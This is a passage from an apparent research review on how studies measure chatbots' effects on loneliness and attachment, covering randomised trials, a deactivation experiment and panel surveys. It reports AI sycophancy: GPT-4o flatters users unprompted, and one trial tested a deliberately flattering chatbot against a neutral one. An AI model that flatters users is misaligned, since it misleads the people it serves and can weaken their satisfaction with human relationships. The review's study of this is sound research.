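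The trial had no randomised group without a chatbot, so it did not directly test whether talking to one helped. People who discussed personal matters with the chatbot for a month ended in about the same emotional health as people in another trial who had a single session, while those who discussed policy ended slightly better. This is weak evidence against the idea of chatbots as confidants, but differences between the people in the two trials could also explain it.

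### From one frozen model to later products

A finding about Llama-3.1-70B would be of limited interest if it applied only to Llama-3.1-70B. Kirk and colleagues offer a way to carry it over. When they scored 100 models for relationship-seeking, they gave the same prompts to Llama at each of the five doses and had the same grader score its replies. This makes it possible to express any model's warmth as a dose of Llama:

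1. Score the replies of the product, which gives a number $s$.
2. Find the dose $\lambda^*$ at which Llama's replies get the same score.
3. Look up the effect of $\lambda^*$ on the trial's dose-response curve.

The median model released in 2025 had a $\lambda^*$ of 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.39), which places it on the rising side of the curve, not far below the peak.

The method could be most useful for predicting the effects of updates. Suppose a company makes its chatbot warmer. If the update raises the chatbot's score from 0.28 to 0.5, the curve predicts more attachment, but if it raises the score from 0.5 to 1, the curve predicts less. A researcher who knew only that the new version was warmer could not tell whether to expect more attachment or less. A team could score a new snapshot within a day and use the curve to make a prediction before starting a new trial.

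The prediction depends on several assumptions. One is that a single score captures whatever affects people. Two chatbots with the same score may differ in how much they flatter, how good their advice is or how well they remember. Flattery rose along with warmth in the trial, but a company might reduce one in its product and leave the other. Another assumption is that the curve would have the same shape with a different underlying model. This one seems the most likely to fail with newer models. A dose of 1 may have put people off because Llama's emotional displays were clumsy. If so, a more skilful model could be just as warm without putting people off, which would move the peak.

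The score also comes from single replies through an API, not from long use of an app. Nobody in the trial talked to a chatbot at 0.28, so the predicted effect comes from a smooth curve drawn through results at five other doses. The confidence interval covers the uncertainty in matching the scores but not in these other assumptions. The curve also describes people who had one dose throughout, so it can't be used to predict how someone would feel if their chatbot went from 0.5 to 0 overnight.

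Researchers could test the main assumption directly by steering a second, newer open-weight model to the same five scores and repeating the trial. If the two curves matched, researchers would have good reason to trust predictions for a third model. Until someone does this, 0.28 is best treated as a plausible guess about where products stand, and the predicted effects as hypotheses.

### Three weeks of flattery

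Another trial deliberately varied sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used a single dated snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-11-20, for every chatbot. They ran their experiments between January and April 2026, when the snapshot was more than a year old.

Researchers randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to one of four conditions. One group talked to a sycophantic chatbot, which supported the user's view. A second talked to a neutral chatbot, which set out several perspectives. Because GPT-4o tends to flatter users even when not instructed to, the researchers ran each neutral reply through it again to remove approving language. A third group talked to a challenging chatbot, which looked for flaws in the user's reasoning, and a fourth had no chatbot. The chatbot users had 12 conversations over three weeks on topics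 such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, so that agreement could do harm.

The software erased the chat history after every conversation, so the chatbot could not adapt to a person, and each session offered the same treatment apart from randomness in the replies. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot still felt increasingly understood by it. That change must have come from the users. A trial with memory could not have shown this, because the user and the chatbot would both have been changing.

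On the main measure, people with the sycophantic chatbot still preferred friends and family to the chatbot for personal advice, but by 0.37 points less on a 7-point scale than the neutral group did. They were also less satisfied with their interactions with other people, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they did not spend less time with others.

The difference in satisfaction is 0.19 points, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and there are reasons to treat it as provisional. Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, not as one of their four main outcomes. Of those four, only the preference for advice differed between the sycophantic and neutral groups. The sycophantic chatbot had no clear effect on how well people felt understood by others, their intellectual humility or how favourably they compared themselves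 with the average person. The researchers corrected for multiple comparisons between groups within a hypothesis, but not for the number of outcomes in the study.

The comparison is also between two chatbots. It suggests that a flattering chatbot leaves people less satisfied than a neutral one, but it doesn't show how either compares with using no chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference in general mood and wellbeing among users of the three chatbots, which agrees with what Kirk and colleagues found for warmth using another model in another country.

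There is probably little time left to check the result on satisfaction. When Wolfrath and colleagues looked in July 2026, GPT-4o had no retirement date on the API. By the end of October, a developer on OpenAI's forum was objecting to a shutdown on 14 January 2027. If that date is right, the study's instructions, data and code will remain public, but nobody outside OpenAI will be able to rerun the study on the same model after the shutdown. Kirk and colleagues' trial has this problem only because GPT-4o wrote the summaries that served as the chatbot's memory for half the participants.

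### A designed friend and a human stranger

The University of British Columbia (UBC) trial compared a chatbot with a person. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that 296 first-semester students were randomly assigned to one of three activities for two weeks. Some texted daily with another first-year student they did not know. Others chatted with "Sam", a chatbot designed as an ideal supportive friend. The rest wrote one sentence a day about their day. All three groups used Discord, a messaging app. The students completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire, before the study and again on day 15.

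Only those who texted another student became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, compared with about 2% for those who chatted with Sam and those who kept the journal, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam did help with bad moods, which were milder after a chat than after writing in the journal. Ruo-Ning Li, the lead author, told Hepburn in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?* that Sam had shown much more empathy than the human partners. But the students showed less empathy to Sam than to one another. Li suggests that people may need to give support as well as receive it.

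That explanation fits the results, but the two conditions differed in other ways. The human partner had also just left home, attended the same university and could become a friend. Li reports that about a third of the pairs exchanged contact details. The students may therefore have benefited more from the prospect of friendship than from the texting, and texting a stranger in another city might have helped them less. The trial may also have been too small to detect a difference between Sam and the journal. If the students were split evenly, each group had about 100 people, and a trial of that size could well miss an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation. UBC cautions that the trial does not show that chatbots are harmful, and that more isolated people, such as some older adults, might benefit where students did not.

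404 Media reports that the model was GPT-4o mini but doesn't give a snapshot date, so the students may not all have talked to the same snapshot. A change during the two weeks is unlikely to have mattered much, but a team that wants to repeat the trial needs the date. Sam also remembered earlier conversations and brought them up, so unlike Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbots, it became a somewhat different partner for each student.

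### Assigned chats and chosen relationships

All three trials face the objection that they don't resemble real relationships with chatbots. In those relationships, people choose a chatbot whose character they like and talk to it about subjects that matter to them, often late at night and for months. In the trials, researchers paid or recruited people to talk for a few weeks to a chatbot they had not picked, and the model was well behind those they could use on their phones. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their Llama model was far smaller than the leading systems of the time.

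The UBC trial gives an idea of how much choice might matter. The researchers left the chat rooms open for a week after the trial's two weeks, and only 14% of Sam's users went back, compared with 33% of the human pairs. The trial's result for Sam is an average over a group in which most people chose not to continue. The effect on the 14% could be quite different, but they were only about 14 people, too few for the trial to detect it. In Kirk and colleagues' sample, a third of participants had turned to AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, but only 8% did so weekly.

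The usual defense of holding the model fixed is that only a fixed treatment can be replicated. Michaelov and colleagues argue that findings about a closed model apply reliably only to the specific runs of the specific version tested, and that research on a model goes out of date when the model is retired. A study of people's own relationships with ChatGPT might be far more realistic, but if a second study got different results, nobody could tell whether the first was wrong or the chatbot had changed.

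The reply is correct but answers only part of the objection. A team could repeat Kirk and colleagues' trial perfectly and still learn nothing about someone who has been attached to Replika for two years. The objection is weakest against findings about the direction of a difference, such as that flattery makes people feel more understood than neutrality does. Such findings would be wrong about chosen relationships only if people who choose a chatbot responded in the opposite way. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that effects on their main outcomes depended on people's social ties, agreeableness or prior trust in AI advice, though tests of this kind easily miss moderate differences. The objection is strongest against findings about amounts, such as how attached people become, and against findings of no effect on loneliness or wellbeing. Four weeks of short, assigned conversations may be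 too little to help or harm anyone measurably.

Freezing a model means that it ages, but it doesn't require taking away participants' choice. Researchers could recruit people who already want a companion, let them choose its name and character, and run it for a year on a recent open-weight model. They could then randomly assign how warm each companion is. Such a trial would cost more and raise harder ethical questions, particularly about what happens to the participants' companions at the end, but the treatment would still be repeatable.

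Even with a fixed model, users' expectations can change. Participants who used Llama-3.1 in 2025 compared it with the chatbots of 2025, and those in a repeat trial two years later would compare it with much better ones. The same model might then seem dull or cold. Because of this shifting baseline, an exact replication could fail even if the original finding was right. The researchers would at least know that the model had not changed and could look for the cause in the users, whereas in a trial with a commercial chatbot, both may have changed.

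## Trials with commercial chatbots as people find them

Researchers running a trial with a commercial chatbot choose who uses it, but the company controls how it works. Participants get the same memory, safety filters and interface as ordinary users, so the result is a better guide to everyday use than one from a frozen model. Strictly, the result applies only to people like the participants, using that product during those weeks.

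Suppose researchers randomly assign 100 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks and 100 to go without it. OpenAI updates the model on day 10, and at the end the ChatGPT group scores 3 points higher on a loneliness scale. Because assignment was random, the groups should have been alike at the start, and events such as a public holiday affected both. If the difference is too large to be luck, access to ChatGPT caused it. But the researchers cannot tell whether the old version, the new version or the switch between them was responsible.

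An update that reaches only one of the groups is harder to deal with. If a trial compares ChatGPT's voice mode with its text mode, and OpenAI changes only the text replies halfway through, the randomisation is still sound, but the researchers end up comparing voice with a mixture of old and new text.

### Which version participants used

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that was vulnerable to this problem. Participants in the United States agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 completed the study. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, which combined three forms of the chatbot with three kinds of conversation. The chatbot used text with ChatGPT's default manner, a neutral voice with instructions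 to sound professional, or an engaging voice with instructions to be more expressive. The conversations were about set personal topics, set non-personal topics or anything the participant liked. Standard questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

OpenAI supplied the accounts and set each one up for its condition, which gave the team more control than outsiders would have had, but the model may still have changed during the trial. Fang and colleagues call it GPT-4o, and their methods section gives neither a snapshot nor calendar dates. OpenAI updated GPT-4o more than once without changing its name. On 20 November 2024 it announced an update that made the model's writing "more natural, engaging, and tailored", according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT just improved its creative writing chops* (2024). Another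 followed in March 2025, and Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about new models, noted that its release notes amounted to a single tweet. Without the trial's dates, a reader can't tell whether the November update came during the trial. If it did, it may have affected the text condition more than the two voice conditions, which had their own instructions.

OpenAI could presumably settle this from its records, but repeating the trial would be harder because the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

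Researchers who run trials without a company's help have even less information. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, asked people to use Replika through its app or website, and their methods section names the product but not the version. Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, divided participants among ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini and Pi in July and August 2024. Any of the four companies could have changed the treatment during the five-week study.

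### Assigned conditions and chosen use

The best-known result of the MIT and OpenAI trial is a correlation. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, but the trial had not randomly assigned them to spend more time. Fortune (2025) reported on the basis of this correlation that ChatGPT "might be making its most loyal users lonelier".

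In the March 2025 version of their paper, Fang and colleagues reported that people assigned to either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people assigned to text, after adjusting for time spent. But in their revised abstract, they report no significant effects of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes.

The revised result is more believable, partly because the earlier one adjusted for time spent talking. The assigned form affected that time, which was 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one. Someone who spent six minutes a day on text was keener than most text users, while six minutes was ordinary for the engaging voice. Adjusting for time therefore compares different kinds of people, which undoes part of the randomisation.

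The first set of results also looks too precise. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, the neutral voice group scored 0.04 points lower than the text group, with a p-value of 0.005. Each group had about 327 users, and loneliness at the start predicted loneliness at the end with a coefficient of 0.88. By a rough calculation from those figures, chance alone would often produce a gap that large, so the p-value should have been well above 0.05.

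The revised finding covers three forms of one product, used for about five minutes a day, so it does not show that a chatbot's manner never matters. It also depends on who finished. The researchers enrolled 2,539 people and analysed 981, excluding anyone who missed three days in a row, skipped a survey or strayed from the assigned form. If one form bored people more than another, the final groups may have been less alike than the original ones. It is mildly reassuring that the nine conditions ended up with similar numbers, at least 99 people in each.

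The correlation with daily use remained after the revision, but it was small in the March analysis. Each additional standard deviation of daily use was associated with 0.03 points more loneliness on the 4-point scale and 0.10 points more emotional dependence on a 5-point scale. Heavier use could also be a result of these problems rather than a cause. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, OpenAI's companion report (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), found that people who socialised less at the start went on to use the chatbot more, though the link was weak (r = −0.09).

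Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which removes some of this problem but can't account for what happened later. Someone whose relationship ended in week two might well talk to ChatGPT more and finish the month lonelier, even if ChatGPT had no effect on their loneliness. To find out whether heavier use causes loneliness, researchers would have to assign the amount of use, for instance 5 minutes a day to some people and 40 to others. Even the heaviest user in this trial averaged under 28 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

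### What to compare a chatbot with

Across all nine conditions, participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial became slightly less lonely over the month and socialised slightly less. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes. Phang and colleagues say they would add a group without AI if they ran the trial again.

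Guingrich and Graziano included such a group. They randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or to play *New York Times* word games, such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Word games are a sensible comparison because they also involve typing alone on a phone or computer and reward people for coming back. Participants sent in time-stamped screenshots, which are better evidence of use than most trials have. Those who finished did their task on 6.6 days a week on average.

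The 78 people who completed the trial using Replika did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health from the 77 who completed it playing word games. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support on days 7 and 14 (1.94 against 1.49 out of 5 on day 14), but the difference had gone by day 21. With groups this size, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. The trial would probably have missed an effect on loneliness a quarter as large, and effects of that size become important later in this report.

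Guingrich and Graziano put more weight on a pattern within the Replika group. People who attributed more human qualities to the chatbot also said that it had affected their social lives more (a correlation of 0.52), mostly for the better. Guingrich and Graziano think chatbots influence human relationships through this perception of humanness. That is possible, but they did not assign how human the chatbot seemed. The word-game group showed a weaker correlation of the same kind (0.33), presumably not because Wordle affects friendships by seeming human. Some people may give higher answers to both sorts of question. On the separate questionnaire about social health, people who saw Replika as more human scored no better or worse than the others.

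Chandra and colleagues asked 89 people to talk to one of the four products for at least ten minutes a day about matters such as stress or close relationships, while 60 others kept using AI and the internet as usual. Attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points more in the first group, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 2 to 64. Perceived empathy rose by 26 points more. The groups did not differ significantly in dependence on AI.

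It is unclear whether Chandra and colleagues assigned participants to groups at random. They balanced the groups on gender, mental health conditions and earlier AI use, but mention random distribution only for earlier AI use. The groups looked similar on the traits measured, but they may have differed on others, which full randomisation would have balanced on average. The study is therefore better treated as a comparison of matched groups than as a randomised trial.

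A bigger problem is that the active group rated the product it had received for the study, while the comparison group rated AI in general. Someone who has just started using Pi has little attachment to it and plenty of room for more, while someone rating AI in general may already have settled views. The active group did start with lower ratings of satisfaction and helpfulness. Percentage changes exaggerate gains from a low starting point, because a step from 1 to 2 on a five-point scale counts as a rise of 100%. Some of the extra attachment was probably real. One participant who had used ChatGPT reported crying when saying goodbye to it. But the 33 points are a poor measure of how much attachment ten minutes a day creates.

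### Two weeks without AI assistants

All three studies gave people a chatbot or asked them to use one more. In a deactivation experiment, researchers instead randomly assign existing users to stop using a product for a time. Zhao, Wang and colleagues ran one with 625 ChatGPT users in the United States for *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, a Stanford-led paper that appeared in November 2026.

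The researchers assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to give them up for one day. Because both groups had to stop, taking part felt similar in each. This makes participants less likely to guess what the researchers hope to find, or to leave because they found their condition dull. A Chrome extension blocked 36 AI assistant web addresses, so participants could not just switch from ChatGPT to Claude. The trial therefore estimates the effect of doing without AI assistants in general, not without ChatGPT alone.

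The table gives the differences between the groups in standard deviations. A minus sign means the people who stopped for two weeks scored lower.

| Outcome | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the ban ended | −0.16 | 0.016 |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| Frequency of in-person interaction | +0.18 | 0.019 |
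| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | 0.053 |
| Emotional state two weeks after the ban ended | +0.08 | 0.294 |
| Broader wellbeing two weeks after the ban ended | +0.07 | 0.320 |

A drop of 0.10 standard deviations is small. It would move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the p-value, runs from about −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect might be twice as large or close to zero. Zhao and colleagues had planned the sample to detect effects of 0.3. A significant effect much smaller than a study was designed to detect is more likely than usual to be an overestimate.

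Participants' emotional state and broader wellbeing did not change significantly during the two weeks either. This agrees with the trials of frozen models, which found no effect on general wellbeing over three or four weeks. It also slightly weakens the idea that participants were trying to please the researchers, since they would probably have reported better moods too.

The −0.16 estimate comes from the 442 people who answered a survey two weeks after they could use AI again. The two estimates come from different sets of people and their confidence intervals overlap widely, so we can't conclude that the effect grew. But the later estimate does suggest that the benefit was not just relief at a break. At that point, the people who had stopped for two weeks also reported using AI less than the others did. However, among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT usage data, the two groups did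 not differ significantly. Either the data were too noisy to show a real reduction, or people who had given up AI for two weeks now liked to think of themselves as lighter users. If the second explanation is right, their answers about loneliness might be partly biased in the same way.

In the one-day group, 26% dropped out before the final survey at the end of the two weeks, compared with 14% of the other group, probably because participants who gave up AI for two weeks earned an $80 bonus and the others got $5.71. Unequal drop-out can create a difference where there is none. If the people missing from the two-week group were typical of that group, the effect on loneliness would disappear only if the people missing from the one-day group had improved by about 0.4 standard deviations more than those who stayed. That is a large gap, and a reanalysis that gave extra weight to people resembling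 the dropouts produced similar estimates. Drop-out is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though it could explain part of it.

As far as the researchers could tell, 81% of the people who finished the two weeks without AI kept to the rule completely. The extension could detect messages sent to ChatGPT from any device, but the team relied on participants' own reports for other assistants used on a phone. Breaking the rule would usually make the measured effect too small.

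Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI assistants displace small exchanges with other people. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. The rise in in-person contact is consistent with this explanation. But only 7.7% of participants explicitly mentioned in their written answers that they had turned to people for help they would have sought from AI, and 42% said their social lives had changed little or not at all. The explanation is therefore plausible for a minority of participants, but it hasn't been tested for the rest.

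Thanks to lucky timing, the people who kept their access to ChatGPT probably used much the same default model throughout the trial. The first wave began on 6 May 2026, the day after GPT-5.5 Instant became the default, and the second ended on 7 July, two days before OpenAI began to roll out GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the paper does not include the model version, and OpenAI was rebuilding ChatGPT's memory during the second wave. Even if the model had changed between waves, the trial could not have compared versions, because only 105 of the 625 participants were in the first wave.

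### Who stops for $40 a week

To join the trial, people had to name ChatGPT as their main assistant, use it for at least 15 minutes a day and have used it for at least a month. Chrome had to be their main browser. They also had to accept $40 a week to stop using AI. The researchers screened 7,900 people, invited 1,250 and enrolled 625.

The 15-minute rule leaves out light users, who have less to give up and might well be less affected by stopping, so the result should not be applied to everyone with a ChatGPT account. Within the sample, though, people who used AI for longer each day did not benefit more from stopping. If heavy use makes people lonely, we would expect the heaviest users to benefit most. This is only weak evidence against that claim, because participants estimated their own daily use and the entry rule had already removed the lightest users. But it is another reason not to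 read the correlation in the MIT and OpenAI trial as an effect of time spent.

The payment rule matters more for studying human-AI relationships. A person who would not give up ChatGPT for $40 a week may need it for work, or may be attached to it. Nora might well have refused. The people who accepted used AI mainly for practical tasks. Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84% of them, a fifth had never used AI socially, and relationships or personal reflection made up 3.2% of the topics in their conversations. Zhao and colleagues set out to study everyday practical use, so this is not a flaw in their design, but we can learn little from the trial about people who treat a chatbot as a friend or partner.

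The effect on people who refuse could even have the opposite sign. Suppose 60% of a population would accept the money, and two weeks without AI would lower their loneliness by 0.10. The other 40% would refuse, and losing their chatbot would raise their loneliness by 0.15. The average effect would be 0.6 × (−0.10) + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0. A trial that enrolled only the first group would correctly measure an effect of −0.10 for that group, but a chatbot ban based on that result would leave the population's average loneliness unchanged. It is just as possible that attached users would benefit more than anyone else from stopping, because the chatbot takes up more of their social time. Researchers could get some evidence on this by offering different sums and checking whether the effect changes with the amount people demand, though they would still miss anyone who wouldn't stop for any sum they could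 afford to offer.

### Starting and stopping

It is tempting to read a deactivation experiment backwards: if stopping makes people less lonely, starting must have made them lonelier. The two kinds of trial estimate different quantities:

$$\text{introduction} = E[Y_{\text{start}} - Y_{\text{stay off}} \mid \text{non-users}]$$

$$\text{removal} = E[Y_{\text{stop}} - Y_{\text{carry on}} \mid \text{users}]$$

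Here $Y$ is loneliness at the end of the trial, $E$ is the mean over people, and the words after the bar identify which people. A trial that introduces a chatbot measures how the first weeks of use affect people who were not using one, while a trial that removes it measures how a short break affects existing users. The two groups differ because existing users chose to start using a chatbot. Their circumstances differ too, since a long-standing user may have let friendships lapse or come to rely on the chatbot for things they used to manage without it.

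Stopping for two weeks will not necessarily reverse the effects of a year of use. Suppose that over a year, a chatbot has raised someone's loneliness by 3 points because they see their friends less. In two weeks without it, they revive some of those friendships and their loneliness falls by 1 point, but missing the chatbot adds 2. If we assumed that stopping reverses the effects of use, this net rise of 1 point would wrongly suggest that the chatbot had reduced their loneliness. Zhao and colleagues found a fall in loneliness, so missing AI did not outweigh the benefits of stopping in their sample of mostly practical users, but it might among people in relationships with a chatbot.

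Participants also knew they would get AI back after two weeks, so some may have put off work or conversations until then. They could not do that if they were giving it up for good.

Trials that ask people to start using a chatbot differ even more from trials that ask people to stop when the product keeps changing. People who start today meet the current version, while people who stop today lose that version after forming their habits with earlier ones. In the deactivation experiment, loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI had become more deeply embedded in their routines. But these people had also used earlier versions of ChatGPT, and people who signed up early may differ from later users in other ways. The researchers randomised who stopped, not how long anyone had been a user, so the trial cannot separate these explanations.

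Zhao and colleagues argue that removal trials will become more necessary as people who don't use AI become harder to find. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, for example, almost half of the participants already used ChatGPT's text mode at least a few times a week, so the trial gave them a daily assignment rather than their first experience of a chatbot. Companion products are still new to most people, and 72% of the same participants had never used one. Researchers can therefore still run introduction trials with products like Replika, which are more useful to a parent deciding whether a teenager should start using one. An adult who has confided in ChatGPT for two years and is thinking of quitting would learn more from a removal trial, if it enrolled people like them.

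## Surveys and interviews that follow the same people

A survey can reach people who would never join a trial that took their chatbot away. In a panel survey, researchers question the same people several times, often over a year or more, while participants keep using the chatbots they chose. Because the researchers don't decide who uses a chatbot or which one, they have to infer from the order of events whether chatbot use led to loneliness or the reverse.

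### Which came first

Psychologists usually attempt this with a cross-lagged panel model, which consists of two equations. Write $L_t$ for a person's loneliness at survey $t$ and $U_t$ for their chatbot use:

$$L_t = a_1 + b_1 L_{t-1} + c\,U_{t-1} + e_t$$

$$U_t = a_2 + b_2 U_{t-1} + d\,L_{t-1} + f_t$$

$e_t$ and $f_t$ cover everything else that affects the answers. $c$ shows whether, of two people who were equally lonely in January, the heavier chatbot user was lonelier in May. $d$ shows whether, of two people who used chatbots equally in January, the lonelier one used them more in May. $c$ and $d$ can both be positive, in which case loneliness and chatbot use increase each other.

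Two people with the same loneliness score in January may differ in how lonely they usually are. Suppose both score 60 out of 100, but one usually scores 70 and had a good month, while the other usually scores 50 and had a bad one. By May, each has probably drifted back to their usual level, leaving them 20 points apart. If people who are usually lonelier also tend to use chatbots more, the model will wrongly count part of that gap as an effect of chatbot use.

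The random-intercept version of the model deals with this by giving each person a usual level of loneliness and of use, then applying the two equations only to departures from those levels. Researchers can then test whether people are lonelier than usual after a period in which they used the chatbot more than usual.

The two versions can disagree about the direction of an effect. Cao (2026), in *The Random Intercept Cross-Lagged Panel Model as a Statistical Model*, derives what the ordinary model estimates when people do have stable usual levels. In a hypothetical example, usual levels and departures each have a variance of 1, and usual loneliness and usual use correlate at 0.5. Departures are unrelated to each other and do not last until the next survey, except that each extra unit of use lowers later loneliness by 0.1. Later loneliness then has a covariance of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 with earlier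 use and of 1 with earlier loneliness. The ordinary model's estimate is

$$c = \frac{2 \times 0.4 - 0.5 \times 1}{2 \times 2 - 0.5^2} = +0.08$$

A chatbot that makes people less lonely appears to make them lonelier.

Researchers need at least three surveys to use the random-intercept version, because two are not enough to separate a person's usual score from temporary changes. Even then, the model does not remove confounders that change over time. Rohrer and Murayama (2023), in *These are not the effects you are looking for*, give the example of parties, which make people talkative at once but may keep them happy for days. Talkativeness on one day would then predict happiness on the next even if it had no effect. A breakup that increases both chatbot use and loneliness would bias the model's estimates in the same way. Rohrer and Murayama explain that following the same people does rule out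 confounding by things that stay constant and have constant effects, such as a person's childhood.

The model's average for each survey accounts for changes that shift everyone's loneliness equally, but a chatbot update affects only users, and probably heavy users most. An update may also change $c$ itself, so researchers who estimate a single $c$ for a whole year get an average over versions. Cao's equations allow a different slope for each interval between surveys, which suits a changing chatbot better but requires more data.

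### Loneliness and social use over a year

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Increased use of chatbots for social purposes predicted increased loneliness when measured with a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a decline in connection.

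*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a panel of 2,149 people, half in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States, Canada and Australia. Folk and Dunn surveyed them four times, four months apart, and 979 people answered every time. In each survey, between 26% and 30% had used a chatbot socially, such as for company or advice on life decisions. People who were more emotionally isolated also used chatbots more four months later, so the link ran in both directions.

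Dunn explains the different results by saying that emotional isolation fluctuates, while a sense of social connection is closer to a stable part of how people see themselves. She says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that she would not expect chatbots to reshape someone's whole self-image. This is plausible, but measurement error could also explain the results. One question measures loneliness less precisely than a scale does. Adjusting for an imprecise measure removes only part of the original difference between lonely and less lonely people, and the remaining difference can show up as an association with chatbot use. That would also produce a link with the single question and none with the broader measure.

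Folk and Dunn asked about moves, breakups, new relationships and new children to partly account for outside events. People who had been through a breakup felt less connected four months later but did not use chatbots more, which is evidence against breakups as the hidden cause. The analyses were exploratory, and Folk and Dunn urge caution. They also asked about chatbots in general, so the result averages over every product and version that participants used that year.

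### A year with Character.AI

Recruiting a panel from one product's users narrows down which AI they were using. *Living with AI Companions*, a Stanford-led study, did this with Character.AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that an earlier study from the same lab found lower well-being among people with limited social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. That earlier study surveyed people only once, so it could not show whether the low well-being came before the companion use.

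The team recruited the panel's 1,182 original members, all adults in the United States, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first survey ran from September 2024 to September 2025 and the second from August 2025 to May 2026. The 439 people who answered both did so about 12 months apart on average. They included 108 who had stopped using chatbots by the second survey. The team measured engagement in three ways: how much chatbots had become part of daily life, whether people used them for company, and how willing people were to confide in them. Six questions covered well-being, including life satisfaction, loneliness and social support.

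Engagement tended to persist. Someone who was one standard deviation above average in intensity at the start was about 0.43 standard deviations above average a year later. The team split the link between early engagement and later well-being into indirect and direct parts. The indirect part is how strongly early engagement predicts later engagement, multiplied by how strongly later engagement is associated with later well-being after adjusting for well-being at the start. The direct part is the connection that remains.

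| Early engagement | Direct link with later well-being | Indirect link through later engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.03 (p = 0.509) | −0.03 (p = 0.025) |
| Use for company, from users' own descriptions | −0.03 (p = 0.367) | −0.02 (p = 0.037) |
| Confiding | −0.04 (p = 0.369) | −0.02 (p = 0.048) |

The indirect links are statistically significant but tiny. A fall of 0.03 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile of well-being to about the 49th. The direct links are not significant, but this is weak evidence that they are zero. Their estimates are at least as large as the indirect ones, but less precise.

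A more serious doubt is that the second half of the indirect link compares engagement and well-being in the same survey, so people may have turned to Character.AI in early 2026 because they felt low. To check the timing, the team simulated measures of use between the surveys by mixing each person's two real answers in different proportions. The link with well-being stayed negative but weakened as the mixture gave more weight to the first survey. This is consistent with use having a short-lived effect, but also with unhappy people using chatbots more at the time.

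The team argues that chatbots lower well-being by displacing time with other people. Heavier users reported spending less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. But the team asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, so it could not measure whether that contact had fallen. The deactivation experiment is better evidence of displacement, although its participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks. With only two surveys, the team also could not use the random-intercept model to separate lasting differences between users from changes within them.

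Only 37% of the original 1,182 participants came back, mainly because about 60% had left Prolific and the team could not contact them. Of the roughly 480 still on the site, about 92% answered. The 439 who returned had been less happy and less intensive users than the original group from the start. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but the second average covers only those who returned, so the difference does not measure the effect of a year with Character.AI.

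The question about company also changed. In the first survey, people picked their main reason for using character chatbots from four options. Many turned out to have several reasons, so in the second survey they rated each one separately. Someone who came mainly for entertainment and partly for company would have counted as a non-companionship user in the first survey but could have rated company highly in the second. In both surveys, people also described their relationship with the chatbots in a few keywords, which partly makes up for the change. Among the 331 who were still users, the number whose descriptions mentioned companionship rose from 173 to 217. Part of that rise may reflect longer answers, since the number who described more than one kind of use also rose, from 153 to 180.

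The team could not tell whether or how Character.AI had changed, because it had no access to the company's model updates, moderation policies or design changes. At least one change was public. In November 2025, midway through the second survey, the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats. That ban was not aimed at the participants, who were adults, but other changes may have been. The fieldwork was also so long that one person's year could run from September 2024 to August 2025 and another's from September 2025 to May 2026, and the two could have used almost entirely different versions.

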